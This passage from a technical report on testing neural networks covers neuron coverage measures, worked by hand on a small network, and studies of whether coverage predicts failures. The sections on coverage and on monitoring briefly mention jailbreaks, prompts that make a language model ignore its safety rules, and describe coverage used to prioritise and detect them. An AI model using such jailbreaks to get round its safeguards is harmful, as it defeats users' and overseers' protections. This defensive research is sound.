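A team can best address this objection by using direct and model-based comparisons together. If the team labels clothing and light, the combination difference will show whether dark clothing at night is missing from the tests, regardless of how the network responds to it. Surprise can flag images that are unusual in ways the labelled attributes don't describe.

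The digit experiment by Cody and colleagues supports this combination. Their attributes tracked error only when they included a position on a learned map, but the map alone was not enough. When they also counted as uncovered every image that shared a map region with an uncovered one, the accuracy gap between covered and uncovered images at 45 degrees shrank from 31 percentage points to 16. At 75 and 90 degrees, the covered images were harder than the uncovered ones under this count. The map came from a separate network, not the one under test, so the experiment is only indirect evidence for using surprise. A separate network may even be better, since it won't necessarily confuse the same inputs as the network under test.

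For each test image, a team can compare the two results:

| | Low surprise | High surprise |
|---|---|---|
| **Combination in the training data** | Probably a familiar condition | Look for an unlisted attribute, a wrong label or a damaged image |
| **Combination missing from the training data** | Check whether the network has mistaken the image for something familiar | Probably a new condition for the network |

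Images with a missing combination and low surprise deserve close attention. If the detector finds the pedestrians in these images, it has probably generalised from similar conditions. If it misses them, the team has found a failure that surprise alone would not have flagged. But if nobody has listed dark clothing as an attribute, and the network treats people wearing it as empty road, neither comparison will show that the tests lack such people. The team would have to learn about this gap from another source, such as incident records.

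## Computing neuron coverage

Surprise adequacy compares the outputs of a whole layer with those from training. Most white-box measures use the same outputs but consider each neuron separately, which gives the tester a definite list of coverage items. The measures differ in when a neuron counts as covered. The three-neuron network, for which one input gave full code coverage, is small enough that these measures can be calculated by hand.

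### Measures of single neurons

Neuron coverage asks whether each neuron's output exceeds a threshold, usually zero, in some test:

neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds the threshold for at least one test) ÷ (all neurons)

The review by Tambon and colleagues wrongly prints this formula with "for all" tests instead of "at least one". A neuron would then have to be active in every test to count as covered, so adding tests could lower coverage but never raise it. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) gives the correct general form, in which an item is covered if at least one test covers it.

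The three neurons respond to four inputs as follows:

| Input | h1 | h2 | h3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The first three inputs each activate a different neuron, so together they give 100% neuron coverage. With "for all", the result would be 0%.

Three further measures need the range of each neuron's output on the training data, from its lowest value to its highest:

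- k-multisection coverage divides each range into k equal sections and gives the share of all sections that the tests reach.
- Strong activation coverage is the share of neurons that some test pushes above the top of their range.
- Boundary coverage has two items for each neuron, an output above the range and an output below it.

Top-k coverage is the share of neurons whose output is among the k highest in their layer for at least one test input. Computing it requires no training data.

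Suppose every neuron's output ran from 0 to 1 in training, and the tester chooses four sections per neuron.

| Measure | First three inputs | With (2, 0) added |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 3 of 3 (100%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| 4-section coverage | 6 of 12 (50%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Strong activation coverage | 0 of 3 (0%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| Boundary coverage | 0 of 6 (0%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| Top-1 coverage | 3 of 3 (100%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |

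The first three inputs produce only outputs of 0 and 1, which lie in the bottom and top sections. Four more inputs, (1, 0.4), (0.4, 1), (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1), would fill the middle sections and bring 4-section coverage to 100%. The input (2, 0) fills no new section because it takes h1 above its range. Strong activation coverage counts such outputs. Boundary coverage cannot exceed 50% in this network because a ReLU never outputs less than 0.

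A high figure for strong activation coverage is not a sensible target for nominal tests, because it means the tests produced activations above those seen in training. That may be right for off-nominal inputs but would be odd for ordinary driving.

The names are not fully standardized. Huang and colleagues use "neuron boundary coverage" for the upper boundary alone, and they count a neuron as multisection covered only when the tests have reached all its sections. Under that rule, the first three inputs would cover none of the three neurons. A coverage report should therefore print the formula next to the name.

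### Pairs of neurons in adjacent layers

None of these measures checks whether one neuron affects another. *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues) adapted MC/DC to do this. Each coverage item is a pair of neurons in adjacent layers, and covering a pair takes two tests. Between the two tests, the earlier neuron must change, no other neuron in its layer may switch on or off, and the later neuron must change as a result.

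To try this out, the three-neuron network needs a neuron in a second layer:

g = max(0, h1 + h2 + h3 − 0.5)

A "sign" change means that a neuron switches between active and inactive. A "value" change means that its value changes considerably without such a switch. Combining these gives four variants:

| Variant | Earlier neuron | Later neuron | Two tests that cover a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign–sign | Switches | Switches | (0, 0) and (1, 0), for h1 and g |
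| Value–sign | Changes in value | Switches | (0.2, 0) and (1, 0), for h1 and g |
| Sign–value | Switches | Changes in value | (1, 1) and (1.5, 0.5), for h1 and g |
| Value–value | Changes in value | Changes in value | (1, 1) and (2, 2), for h3 and g |

The inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) achieve 100% neuron coverage but 0% sign–sign coverage, because moving between any two of them switches two neurons at once. Adding (0, 0), which activates no neurons, raises sign–sign coverage to 100%, because each of the other inputs differs from (0, 0) in exactly one neuron, and g switches on every time.

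For the value variants, the tester must decide how large a change has to be to count. Sun and colleagues required the later neuron's value to at least double for sign–value coverage and to grow at least fivefold for value–value coverage. They set no minimum for the earlier neuron, so two tests could cover every pair that shares a later neuron without showing which earlier neuron caused the change.

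Coverage also depends on whether a neuron counts as active when its weighted sum is exactly zero. Sun and colleagues count it as active, while ISO/IEC/IEEE requires an output above zero. Under the first rule, the input (1, 1) alone gives 100% neuron coverage of the three-neuron network, and the four inputs that gave 100% sign–sign coverage cover only one pair of the three. Sun and colleagues' worked example of sign–sign coverage depends on their rule, because a second neuron's sum goes from exactly 0 to 2 and would otherwise count as switching. Sums of exactly zero should be rare in a large trained network, but they are common in the small examples that teams use to check their tools.

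Replacing one photograph with another usually switches many neurons at once, so testers have to construct the second input by slightly changing the first. Sun and colleagues did this with linear programming for small networks and a gradient search for large ones. On ten networks that classify handwritten digits, their generated tests reached 86.7% to 100% sign–sign coverage.

### Settings that move the figure

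Usman and colleagues built a tool called DNNCov that computes all these measures and applied it to several networks with their standard test sets. LeNet-1 and LeNet-5 classify handwritten digits, ResNet20 classifies small colour photographs, and TinyTaxiNet helps steer an aircraft on the ground.

| Coverage (%) | LeNet-1 | LeNet-5 | ResNet20 | TinyTaxiNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron, threshold 0 | 100.0 | 96.1 | 100.0 | 67.7 |
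| Neuron, threshold 0.5 | 31.0 | 74.0 | 99.2 | 61.8 |
| Neuron, threshold 0.75 | 23.8 | 67.1 | 14.0 | 52.9 |
| 10 sections | 95.0 | 90.7 | 98.8 | 62.4 |
| 1,000 sections | 60.2 | 59.1 | 71.2 | 43.5 |
| Boundary | 0.9 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| Strong activation | 0.9 | 1.2 | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| Sign–sign | 5.8 | 10.6 | 24.7 | 27.6 |
| Sign–value | 63.5 | 8.4 | 51.6 | 28.7 |
| Value–sign | 23.1 | 13.7 | 52.2 | 41.7 |
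| Value–value | 100.0 | 15.2 | 99.6 | 46.9 |

The threshold has a large effect on neuron coverage. For ResNet20, raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 lowers coverage from 99.2% to 14.0% with the same network and images, so the coverage plan should state the threshold.

Coverage at a fixed threshold also depends on the scale of the outputs, which can be arbitrary. A ReLU network computes the same function if someone halves all the weights and constants in one layer and doubles the weights that the next layer applies to its outputs. In the three-neuron network, this would reduce the outputs of 1 to 0.5, so coverage at a threshold of 0.75 would fall from 100% to 0%.

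For each input, some tools rescale each layer's outputs to range from 0 to 1. The highest output in a layer then always becomes 1, however small it was. For the input (0.1, 0), h1 outputs 0.1, but after rescaling it exceeds any threshold below 1.

Multisection and boundary measures avoid the scale problem because the training range shrinks or grows with the outputs, but they are sensitive to unusual training data. If a few strange images had stretched every training range from 0–1 to 0–10, all the outputs for the first three inputs would fall into the bottom section, and 4-section coverage would drop from 50% to 25%.

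As with the buckets of surprise coverage, covering 1,000 sections takes at least 1,000 tests.

Testers must also decide what counts as a neuron. In an image network, a filter detects the same small pattern at every position in the image. Sun and colleagues trained a network with 20 filters in one layer, 40 in the next and 128 ordinary neurons after that. They count a filter separately at each position, which gives 14,208 hidden neurons. Counting each filter once would give only 188, but a filter could then count as covered even if it had never responded to anything on the left side of the image.

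Testers of language models must also decide which values to count as neurons. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) counts the outputs of attention modules, which relate each word to the others, and of the feed-forward modules that follow them. It leaves out the intermediate values that an attention module uses to calculate its output. Including those values would change the denominator and probably the coverage percentage.

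DNNCov's top-k results show how far a tool can depart from a measure's definition. Raising k can only add neurons to the top k, so coverage should never fall. But for LeNet-1, it fell from 88.6% at k = 10 to 1.0% at k = 1,000. These figures would make sense if the tool counted each rank from 1 to k as a separate item for each neuron. The other LeNet-1 percentages fit a total of 42 neurons, which would give 42,000 items at k = 1,000. Because a neuron can't rank lower than the size of its layer allows (13th in a layer of 12, for example), only 420 of those items are possible, and the reported 1.0% would mean that the tests had covered all of them.

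### TaxiNet

TinyTaxiNet takes runway images of 8 by 16 pixels and estimates how far an aircraft's nose is from the centre line and how far its heading is off. At a threshold of 0, its 7,386 test images gave the lowest neuron coverage of any network in the table. Usman and colleagues suggest that these simulated images may not have tested the network's behaviour sufficiently.

Another possible explanation is that the gap lies in the network rather than in the test set. The percentages fit a network of 34 neurons, of which the tests activated 23. The other 11 may also be inactive for all the training images. If so, they would also account for most of the low multisection result. The tests reached 212 of 340 sections, but 110 sections belong to the inactive neurons. Coverage of the remaining 23 neurons could be as high as 212 of 230 sections, or 92%, which is similar to LeNet-5.

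A team can check this by running the training set through the network. If a neuron is active in training but not in the tests, the team should look at the training images that activate it and see whether the tests lack similar ones. If the neuron is inactive in training too, pruning it may be appropriate, as Usman and colleagues suggest. The team then needs to test the pruned network.

Usman and colleagues also checked whether the measures respond to variety. They made six sets of 800 digit images, ranging from a single digit to all ten. Neuron coverage with a threshold of 0 was 100% for every set. Sign–sign and sign–value coverage were 0% for every set. With the other 11 settings, coverage was highest for the set with all ten digits.

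Sun and colleagues, by contrast, found that sign–sign coverage rose steadily as they added digits. The results probably differ because Sun and colleagues used pairs of single neurons in this experiment, while Usman and colleagues grouped neurons by filter to save time, and a group counts as switching only if every neuron in it switches. Studies of similar networks can therefore use "sign–sign coverage" for quite different measurements.

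### Computing cost

Ren and colleagues compare how the cost of each measure grows, leaving aside the cost of running the model itself.

| Measure | Values to store | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | One per neuron | Tests × neurons |
| k-multisection coverage | k + 2 per neuron | Tests × k × neurons, plus a pass over the training data |
| Sign–sign coverage | One per neuron and per connection | Tests² × neurons² |

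In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) count 26,570 neurons in a version of ResNet50, a common image network. For 10,000 tests, neuron coverage takes about 266 million checks. The formula for sign–sign coverage gives about 7 × 10¹⁶ checks, because it compares every test with every other. Yuan and colleagues found sign–sign coverage infeasible for modern networks, and Ren and colleagues left it out of their experiments on language models with up to seven billion parameters. Ren and colleagues also left out top-k coverage, because it requires sorting every layer's outputs for each test.

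Sun and colleagues reduced the computation by covering fewer pairs. For VGG16, a large image network, they drew 2,000 pairs at random, with a group of neurons as the earlier member of each pair. A random sample of that size estimates the coverage of all pairs to within about two percentage points, provided the report gives coverage as a fraction of the sampled pairs. For smaller networks, they kept only the ten strongest connections into each neuron and obtained similar coverage.

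For the simpler measures, computing time may depend more on how the code is written than on the formula. Yuan and colleagues found that existing tools spent over 80% of testing time calculating coverage, mostly in slow loops. Rewriting the calculation as matrix operations, which graphics processors handle well, made it more than 100 times faster. Whether coverage is worth even this reduced computing time depends on how well it predicts failures.

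### NLC: spread and correlation in a layer

Yuan and colleagues object to treating neurons as separate units. The neurons in a layer work together, and a threshold discards most of the information in their outputs. They propose eight requirements for a better measure, including that it use the continuous outputs, account for correlations between neurons, and have no settings for the user to choose. By their assessment, their own measure, neural coverage (NLC), meets all eight.

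NLC starts from the variance of each neuron's output, which is the average squared distance from its mean. For every two neurons in a layer, it adds their covariance, the average product of their distances from their means. Covariance is positive if the two outputs tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. For a layer of m neurons,

NLC of the layer = (sum of the absolute values of all m² variances and covariances) ÷ m²

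The network's NLC is the sum of its layers' NLCs. Storing the values needed to compute a layer's NLC takes memory proportional to the square of the layer's width. A layer of 10,000 neurons needs 100 million values, or 400 megabytes at four bytes each.

For the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), each of the three neurons has a variance of 2/9, and each pair has a covariance of −1/9. The absolute values of the nine entries in the covariance matrix add up to 4/3, and dividing by 9 gives an NLC of 0.148. Adding the input (2, 0), which takes h1 to a new extreme, raises the NLC to 0.222.

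Adding (0, 0) to the first three inputs lowers NLC from 0.148 to 0.104, because an input that activates nothing reduces the spread of the outputs. Yet the same input raised sign–sign coverage from 0% to 100%. To prevent such drops, Yuan and colleagues ignore any new test that does not increase NLC.

### Does NLC measure coverage?

In a critique published in January 2026, Kim and colleagues argue that NLC is not a coverage criterion. It has no finite set of items to cover and no maximum, so a tester cannot turn it into a percentage or use it to decide when to stop. A stable value could mean that the tests have explored nearly all of the network's behaviour, as Yuan and colleagues suggest, or only that the new tests resemble the old ones.

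The rule about ignoring tests also makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If (0, 0) comes last in the three-neuron example, the rule discards it and NLC stays at 0.148. If it comes first, each later input raises NLC, but the final value is only 0.104. Kim and colleagues measured this effect by shuffling the test images 20 times for each of three image networks. The lowest result was up to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and up to 10.42% below it on the larger ImageNet set. These differences are much smaller than in the three-neuron example, but large enough to reverse the ranking of two test sets of similar quality.

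Adding up the layers can also let one layer dominate NLC. In Kim and colleagues' measurements, the last layer supplied over 89% of the total, so they recommend reporting each layer separately. They also show that two layers with different patterns of correlation can have the same NLC, and propose replacing the sum within each layer with the determinant, a single number that reflects the volume the outputs occupy. However, the determinant takes a lot of computation for wide layers, and a single neuron that never varies would make the whole layer's score zero.

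Kim and colleagues are right that NLC is not coverage in the usual sense. It is closer to a diversity score, and a team could use it as one, for instance to compare two candidate test sets in a fixed order.

They also dispute the experiments in which NLC outperformed older measures. In one experiment, Yuan and colleagues compared a full test set with sets made by adding random noise to copies of 100 images, or by shuffling the words of 100 texts. Yuan and colleagues assumed that a good measure must rank the full set first. For film reviews, NLC was 1,280 for the full set, 11 for a set of shuffled copies of the same size, and 133 for a set of shuffled copies ten times as large. Multisection coverage with 10 sections was highest for the larger set of copies.

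Kim and colleagues reply that noisy copies can produce varied responses in a network. They found that sets built from 100 randomly chosen photographs produced nearly the same average pattern of neuron outputs as the full test set. The assumed ranking therefore need not hold for every definition of diversity. But an average can stay nearly the same when rare inputs are lost, and 100 photographs still show at most 100 scenes. For safety testing, Yuan and colleagues' assumption seems more reasonable.

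The other disputed experiment used 1,000 test images with small adversarial changes that did not alter the network's answers. Yuan and colleagues expected this set to score lower than the 10,000 original images, and NLC was the only measure that scored it lower. Kim and colleagues made similar changes to the CIFAR-10 test images and ran the altered and original images on 101 deliberately faulty versions of a network. The altered images exposed 46 of the faulty versions and the originals exposed 44. This difference is too small to show that the altered images are better tests, but it gives no reason to think they are worse. However, Yuan and colleagues also based their expected ranking on the sizes of the sets, and a set a tenth as large might still expose fewer faults.

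## Judging whether neuron coverage predicts failures

A safety team would have good reason to measure neuron coverage if test suites with higher coverage found more of the failures that matter in use. Toohey, Raunak and Binkley (2021) describe this link as a hypothesis in *From Neuron Coverage to Steering Angle*, and most of the experiments since 2017 provide evidence against it.

### What can distort the comparison

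In the basic experiment, researchers assemble many test suites, measure the neuron coverage of each, count the failures each one finds, and check whether suites with higher coverage find more failures. This can happen even when coverage has nothing to do with failures.

The most obvious reason neuron coverage can correlate with the number of failures found is suite size. Suppose a detector misses 5% of pedestrians in all conditions. If each image shows one pedestrian, a suite of 100 images will produce about five failures, and a suite of 1,000 will produce about 50. If the larger suite includes the smaller one, its neuron coverage will be at least as high. Coverage and failures can therefore increase together just because there are more images. Researchers can avoid this by comparing suites of equal size.

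Many experiments also use adversarial inputs in place of real failures, because real failures are rare in a good network and finding them requires labelled data. An adversarial image can push neurons to values that ordinary images never produce, which raises coverage. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* cites earlier studies that found a positive correlation between coverage and errors when the test sets contained adversarial inputs, but no significant correlation for natural inputs, which are a carmaker's main concern.

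A third problem is that any new input may activate new neurons. If coverage rises after researchers add 1,000 images that the network gets wrong, it might have risen just as much with 1,000 new images that the network gets right. The experiment therefore needs a control group of altered inputs that cause no error.

Finally, near-duplicate images can inflate the number of failures. Once a tester has one image in which the detector misses a pedestrian, changing a few pixels at a time can produce thousands more failures with the same cause. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* therefore groups similar misclassified images and counts each group as one fault.

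### The original case for the measure

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced neuron coverage together with a program that generates tests. The program needs at least two networks that do the same job. It alters an unlabelled image step by step to make the networks give different outputs and to activate neurons that earlier tests left inactive. If one steering network turns right where the others turn left, at least one of them is probably wrong, so nobody has to label the image. In one example, a network correctly steered left for a photograph of a road but right, into the guardrail, for a slightly darker version.

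Part of the case for neuron coverage was a comparison with code coverage. Ten random inputs ran all the code of every network tested, but never activated more than 34% of the neurons at a threshold of 0.75. This is another reason to distrust code coverage, but it does not show that activating the remaining neurons would reveal failures. The neuron coverage that random inputs reach also depends on the settings. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100% neuron coverage, and reports that testing found further failures after coverage was complete.

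A more direct test was to run the program with and without the goal of raising coverage. Pei and colleagues did this three times, each time starting from 2,000 images of handwritten digits:

| Run | Disagreements found, without coverage goal | Disagreements found, with coverage goal | Average change to image, without goal | Average change to image, with goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 871 | 776 | 237.9 | 283.3 |
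| 2 | 789 | 680 | 194.6 | 253.2 |
| 3 | 734 | 658 | 170.8 | 182.7 |

With the coverage goal, the program found 10% to 14% fewer disagreements. Pei and colleagues rightly reply that the number of failures is a poor measure of quality, since many may share a cause. They also say that the failures found with the coverage goal were more diverse, but they measured diversity as the total difference in pixel values between each generated image and its original. A larger difference means that the program altered the images more, and heavily altered images can still all fail for the same reason.

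### Raising coverage on purpose

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested the claim on a much larger scale. They added a term that rewards activating more neurons to two standard methods for generating adversarial images. They varied the weight of this term and other settings to produce 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for eight networks. Six classify images and two predict a car's steering angle.

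They then calculated how neuron coverage correlated with three properties of the suites. The first was the share of images that fooled the network, which they treated as the rate of defects found. The second was how natural the images looked, according to two automatic scores. The third was how evenly the network's answers were spread over the possible outputs, measured with the normalised Shannon index. They calculated 64 correlations for defects, one for each combination of eight networks, two attack methods and four thresholds.

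| Property | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread of outputs | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Both strong positive correlations for defects came from the same network under the same attack. A similar network with fewer layers had weak negative correlations at the same thresholds. A team could not know in advance whether the correlation would be positive or negative for its own network.

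The outputs became less even because some classes activate more neurons than others, so raising coverage pushes the altered images towards those classes. If lorries activated more of a detector's neurons than pedestrians did, a program designed to raise coverage would tend to produce images that the detector classifies as lorries. *NCCR* (2025) also found that images of the same class produce very similar neuron outputs, and concluded that blindly trying to increase neuron coverage is unreasonable.

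The equal suite sizes remove one source of distortion, but all the defects in this experiment are adversarial. The design also makes coverage compete with attack success. As Harel-Canada and colleagues gave more weight to coverage, the average share of successful attacks fell from 65% to 35%. Piat, Fadili and Jurie (2023) found a similar effect in *Exploring the Connection between Neuron Coverage and Adversarial Robustness in DNN Classifiers*. One attack reduced a network's accuracy on small photographs from 82% to 13%, but only to 79% when it also had to raise coverage.

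These results are strong evidence against making coverage a direct goal when generating adversarial tests. They are weaker evidence about suites of ordinary photographs, where nobody has accepted fewer failures in exchange for higher coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues report a lack of correlation but say they do not claim that neuron coverage is useless.

*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* comes closer to the carmaker's situation because it uses natural images and counts groups of similar errors. It found no correlation between neuron coverage and the number of faults, or between neuron coverage and the diversity of a test suite's images.

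### Detecting people in crowds

Most of these studies used small images of digits or single objects. Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, worked with a detector that finds people in crowded scenes, which is much closer to the pedestrian example. They set aside about 5,000 images and altered them, for example by changing the brightness, blurring, flipping, cropping or using an adversarial attack. If the detector did much worse on an altered image than on the original, they counted the altered image as a bug. They then added the bugs to the training data and retrained the detector.

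To find out whether coverage helps, they repeated the process but counted an altered image as a bug only if it also had higher coverage than the original. They tried this with neuron coverage, boundary coverage and strong activation coverage. Retraining improved the detector's scores by 26% to 64% on average, depending on the kind of alteration, but they found no benefit from requiring higher coverage.

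In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) offer some support for coverage-guided testing. They repeated an earlier study and confirmed that coverage-guided programs find fewer defects than gradient-based attacks, which calculate the change to the input that will increase the network's error fastest. But retraining the network on gradient-based attacks did not repair the defects that the coverage-guided programs had found. The two methods therefore seem to find different kinds of defect, and a team that uses only gradient-based attacks may miss some.

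### Errors and harmless noise in language models

*Antidote or Placebo?*, a study of language models by Ren and colleagues, is the experiment that best separates novelty from error. It tested seven measures: neuron, multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage, two versions of NLC, and a measure that estimates which connections between neurons show a causal effect in the tests. The paper's introduction gives five models and four tasks, but the description of the experiments lists six of each because it includes two text-generation tasks.

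For the main comparison, they started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered copies of each. One copy had a small change that left the answer the same, such as "Htow" for "How". The other had a change that made the model answer wrongly, such as "medicwne" for "medicine". They added each set of copies to the originals and measured how much coverage rose. For models that only generate text from left to right, such as GPT-2 and LLaMA, the increases included these:

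| Measure | Increase from harmless changes (percentage points) | Increase from changes that cause errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| 100-section coverage | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Boundary coverage | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| Strong activation coverage | 21.8 | 22.6 |

Nearly all of the 22-point jump in boundary coverage came from adding unfamiliar text. Without the harmless copies for comparison, it would have looked like a strong response to errors. Across all 33 combinations of measure, setting and type of model, errors raised coverage by an average of only 0.32 percentage points more than noise did. The paper also gives this figure as 0.28, and averaging its published table gives 0.23, but the conclusion is the same. About half of the differences were statistically significant, so they are probably real, but they are too small to be useful. Neuron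 coverage at the highest threshold is a partial exception, since errors raised it twice as much as noise did in the models in the table, but the two increases were almost equal in the other types of model.

The measures were much better at detecting variety. Ren and colleagues compared the original texts with sets made of many slightly altered copies of a few texts. They expected coverage to be highest for the originals, lower for a large set of copies and lowest for a small set of copies. Kim and colleagues criticised the work on NLC for assuming this kind of ranking. The ranking held in 26 of 33 cases, or 44 of 55 (the paper prints 56) with the text-generation tasks included. In a similar test, Ren and colleagues expected coverage to rise when a set doubled in size, and to be higher still when the added texts came from a second category. This held in 30 of 33 cases.

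Each ranking partly tests whether a larger set scores higher than a smaller one, which suite size alone could explain. Comparisons between sets of equal size are fairer, and their results are even better. In the published tables, with one obvious misprint corrected, the more varied set scored higher in 30 of 33 cases for copies and 31 of 33 for categories. The rest were ties, mostly because neuron coverage was already close to 100%. However, the contrasts between these sets were extreme. It is much easier to detect that a suite consists of copies of a few texts than to compare two reasonable collections of photographs, for which *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* found no relation between coverage and diversity.

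### Using coverage to guide a search

Ren and colleagues also used coverage to generate tests. A program made 10,000 altered versions of 1,000 texts by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. When an altered text raised coverage without causing an error, the program kept it and altered it again.

| Guidance | Errors found in 10,000 texts |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
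| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| All three | 2,045 |

Neuron coverage alone found 15 more errors than random changes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All three measures together found 456 more, an increase of 4.56 percentage points, or 29% more errors. The abstract gives the same figure, but the introduction gives 3.35%.

This is the best result for coverage in any of these experiments, and it seems to contradict Harel-Canada and colleagues. The results probably differ because the programs used coverage differently. In the earlier experiment, each image had to both fool the network and raise coverage. Here, the program used coverage only to choose which harmless texts to alter again, so coverage did not compete with finding errors.

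The gain still has to justify the time spent computing coverage. The search with all three measures took about 265 seconds, but Ren and colleagues do not report a time for random changes. At the random success rate, about 2,900 more texts would have produced the same 456 additional errors. If generating those texts takes less time than computing coverage, a team would do better to generate more texts. Ren and colleagues also counted every failing text separately, so some of the additional errors may be variations on the same problem.

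### Measuring distance from a safety limit

Downing, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Fuzzing the brain*, avoid several of these problems. They tested networks that turn camera images into electrical pulses for retinal or visual cortex implants meant to give blind people a form of sight. A failure is an output that breaks a safety limit, so identifying one requires no label or adversarial attack. For the retinal implant, the limits included a total current of 6 milliamperes and 100 active electrodes at once. Another rule excludes physically impossible pulses. For example, at 100 pulses a second, each pulse has 10 milliseconds, so a pulse with two 6-millisecond phases does not fit.

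The program altered images at random and kept those that raised coverage. Downing and colleagues compared five white-box measures with six of their own that use only inputs and outputs. One of the six divides each output quantity by its limit and sorts the results into bins. For example, a current of 4.5 milliamperes with a limit of 6 gives 0.75, and any result of 1 or more is at or beyond the limit. A second measure divides the range of every output into bins, whether or not the values are safe.

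For both kinds of implant, these two measures gave the best combination of number and diversity of violations, ahead of all five white-box measures. Every method ran for the same amount of time, so measures that take longer to compute ran fewer tests. This makes the comparison more useful in practice than one based on equal numbers of tests.

The study also shows why counting failures is not enough. One simple method took the image with the most violations and made many small changes to it. It found far more violations than the average method but had a very low diversity score, because it kept finding nearly the same failure.

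The first of the two measures has a built-in advantage because it rewards outputs that approach or cross the limits, and the study then counts how many outputs crossed them. This is a reasonable way to design a test when the limits are known in advance. The second measure ignores the limits and still did well, which suggests that measuring outputs works better than measuring neurons even without this advantage. All the results come from simulated implants.

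A pedestrian detector has no such limits on its outputs, because whether "no pedestrian" is dangerous depends on whether someone is in the road. The carmaker could apply the idea to the whole car instead. In a simulator, it could record how close the car comes to each pedestrian, sort the distances into bins, and look for tests that fill the bins near zero.

### What neuron coverage may still be good for

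Ashmore and Banks rejected neuron coverage as a replacement for code coverage but suggested five other uses for it: deciding whether to collect more training data, comparing training data with verification data, generating additional training inputs, choosing between networks, and monitoring a network in use. They did not test these suggestions with experiments, and the evidence since then differs from one use to another.

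Results conflict on whether generated images are useful as training data. Pei and colleagues added 100 generated images to the training data of three digit classifiers and gained 1% to 3% more accuracy than with the same number of random or adversarial images. Pavlitskaya and colleagues found no such benefit for person detection, a harder and more realistic task.

There is better support for using coverage to compare data sets, as long as the differences are large. Ren and colleagues' results suggest that boundary and strong activation coverage can reveal a test suite that is full of near-copies or lacks a whole category. A team could use these measures as a warning sign, but not to decide which of two varied suites is better. Geometric diversity, which tracked faults more closely and took less time to compute, is probably a better choice for that comparison.

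Teams might also use coverage to decide which tests to run or label first, although Ashmore and Banks did not list this use. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) found that ordering tests by coverage was neither effective nor efficient. But *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) reports good results from using coverage to prioritize jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a language model ignore its safety rules. *RACC* (2026) measures coverage of patterns in the model that represent safety concepts, which consistently worked better than coverage of single neurons. A measure designed around one type of failure seems more useful than one that treats all neurons alike.

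The evidence is against using coverage to choose between networks. Pavlitskaya and colleagues describe a study by Dong and colleagues of 100 image classifiers, in which networks with high coverage were not necessarily more robust to attacks. Piat and colleagues approached the question from the other direction by training networks to have high coverage, using their own measure of how evenly each neuron's outputs fill its range. They then measured accuracy under a standard attack:

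| Training method | House numbers | Clothing | Small photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 24% | 7% | 13% |
| Training that also raises coverage | 47% | 18% | 28% |
| Training on attacked images | 88% | 91% | 71% |

Raising coverage helped a little against this attack, but training on attacked images helped far more, and combining the two methods never beat training on attacked images alone. Piat and colleagues' tables show exceptions to their claim that the coverage method is slightly better than ordinary training on every measure of robustness. Under one of the other attacks, the coverage method lowered accuracy on small photographs from 57% to 24%. More fundamentally, higher coverage need not mean a better network, because rescaling a network's weights can change its coverage at a fixed threshold without changing any of its answers.

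Monitoring may be the most promising of the five uses. Neuron coverage is sensitive to novelty, which makes it a poor predictor of errors but could help a monitor detect unfamiliar inputs, as it is supposed to. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* found significant differences in neuron coverage between normal and malicious prompts, and used them to detect jailbreaks while the model was running. This supports monitoring for one kind of attack on language models. A carmaker would need separate evidence that monitoring works for a camera in fog. False alarms are also likely. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, harmless changes to a text raised boundary coverage almost as much as changes that caused errors, so a monitor based on boundary coverage might reject many inputs the model would have handled correctly.

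## How many tests each condition needs, and in what proportion

Neuron coverage is a poor guide to how many failures remain, so a team needs another way to decide when it has tested a condition enough. Stefani and colleagues count a cell as covered after one data point, and the carmaker's plan specifies 30 encounters. Neither number comes from a required failure rate. A team can use statistics to calculate a number that meets a required failure rate, and to combine the results from separate cells into a failure rate for the whole ODD.

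### Why one pass settles so little

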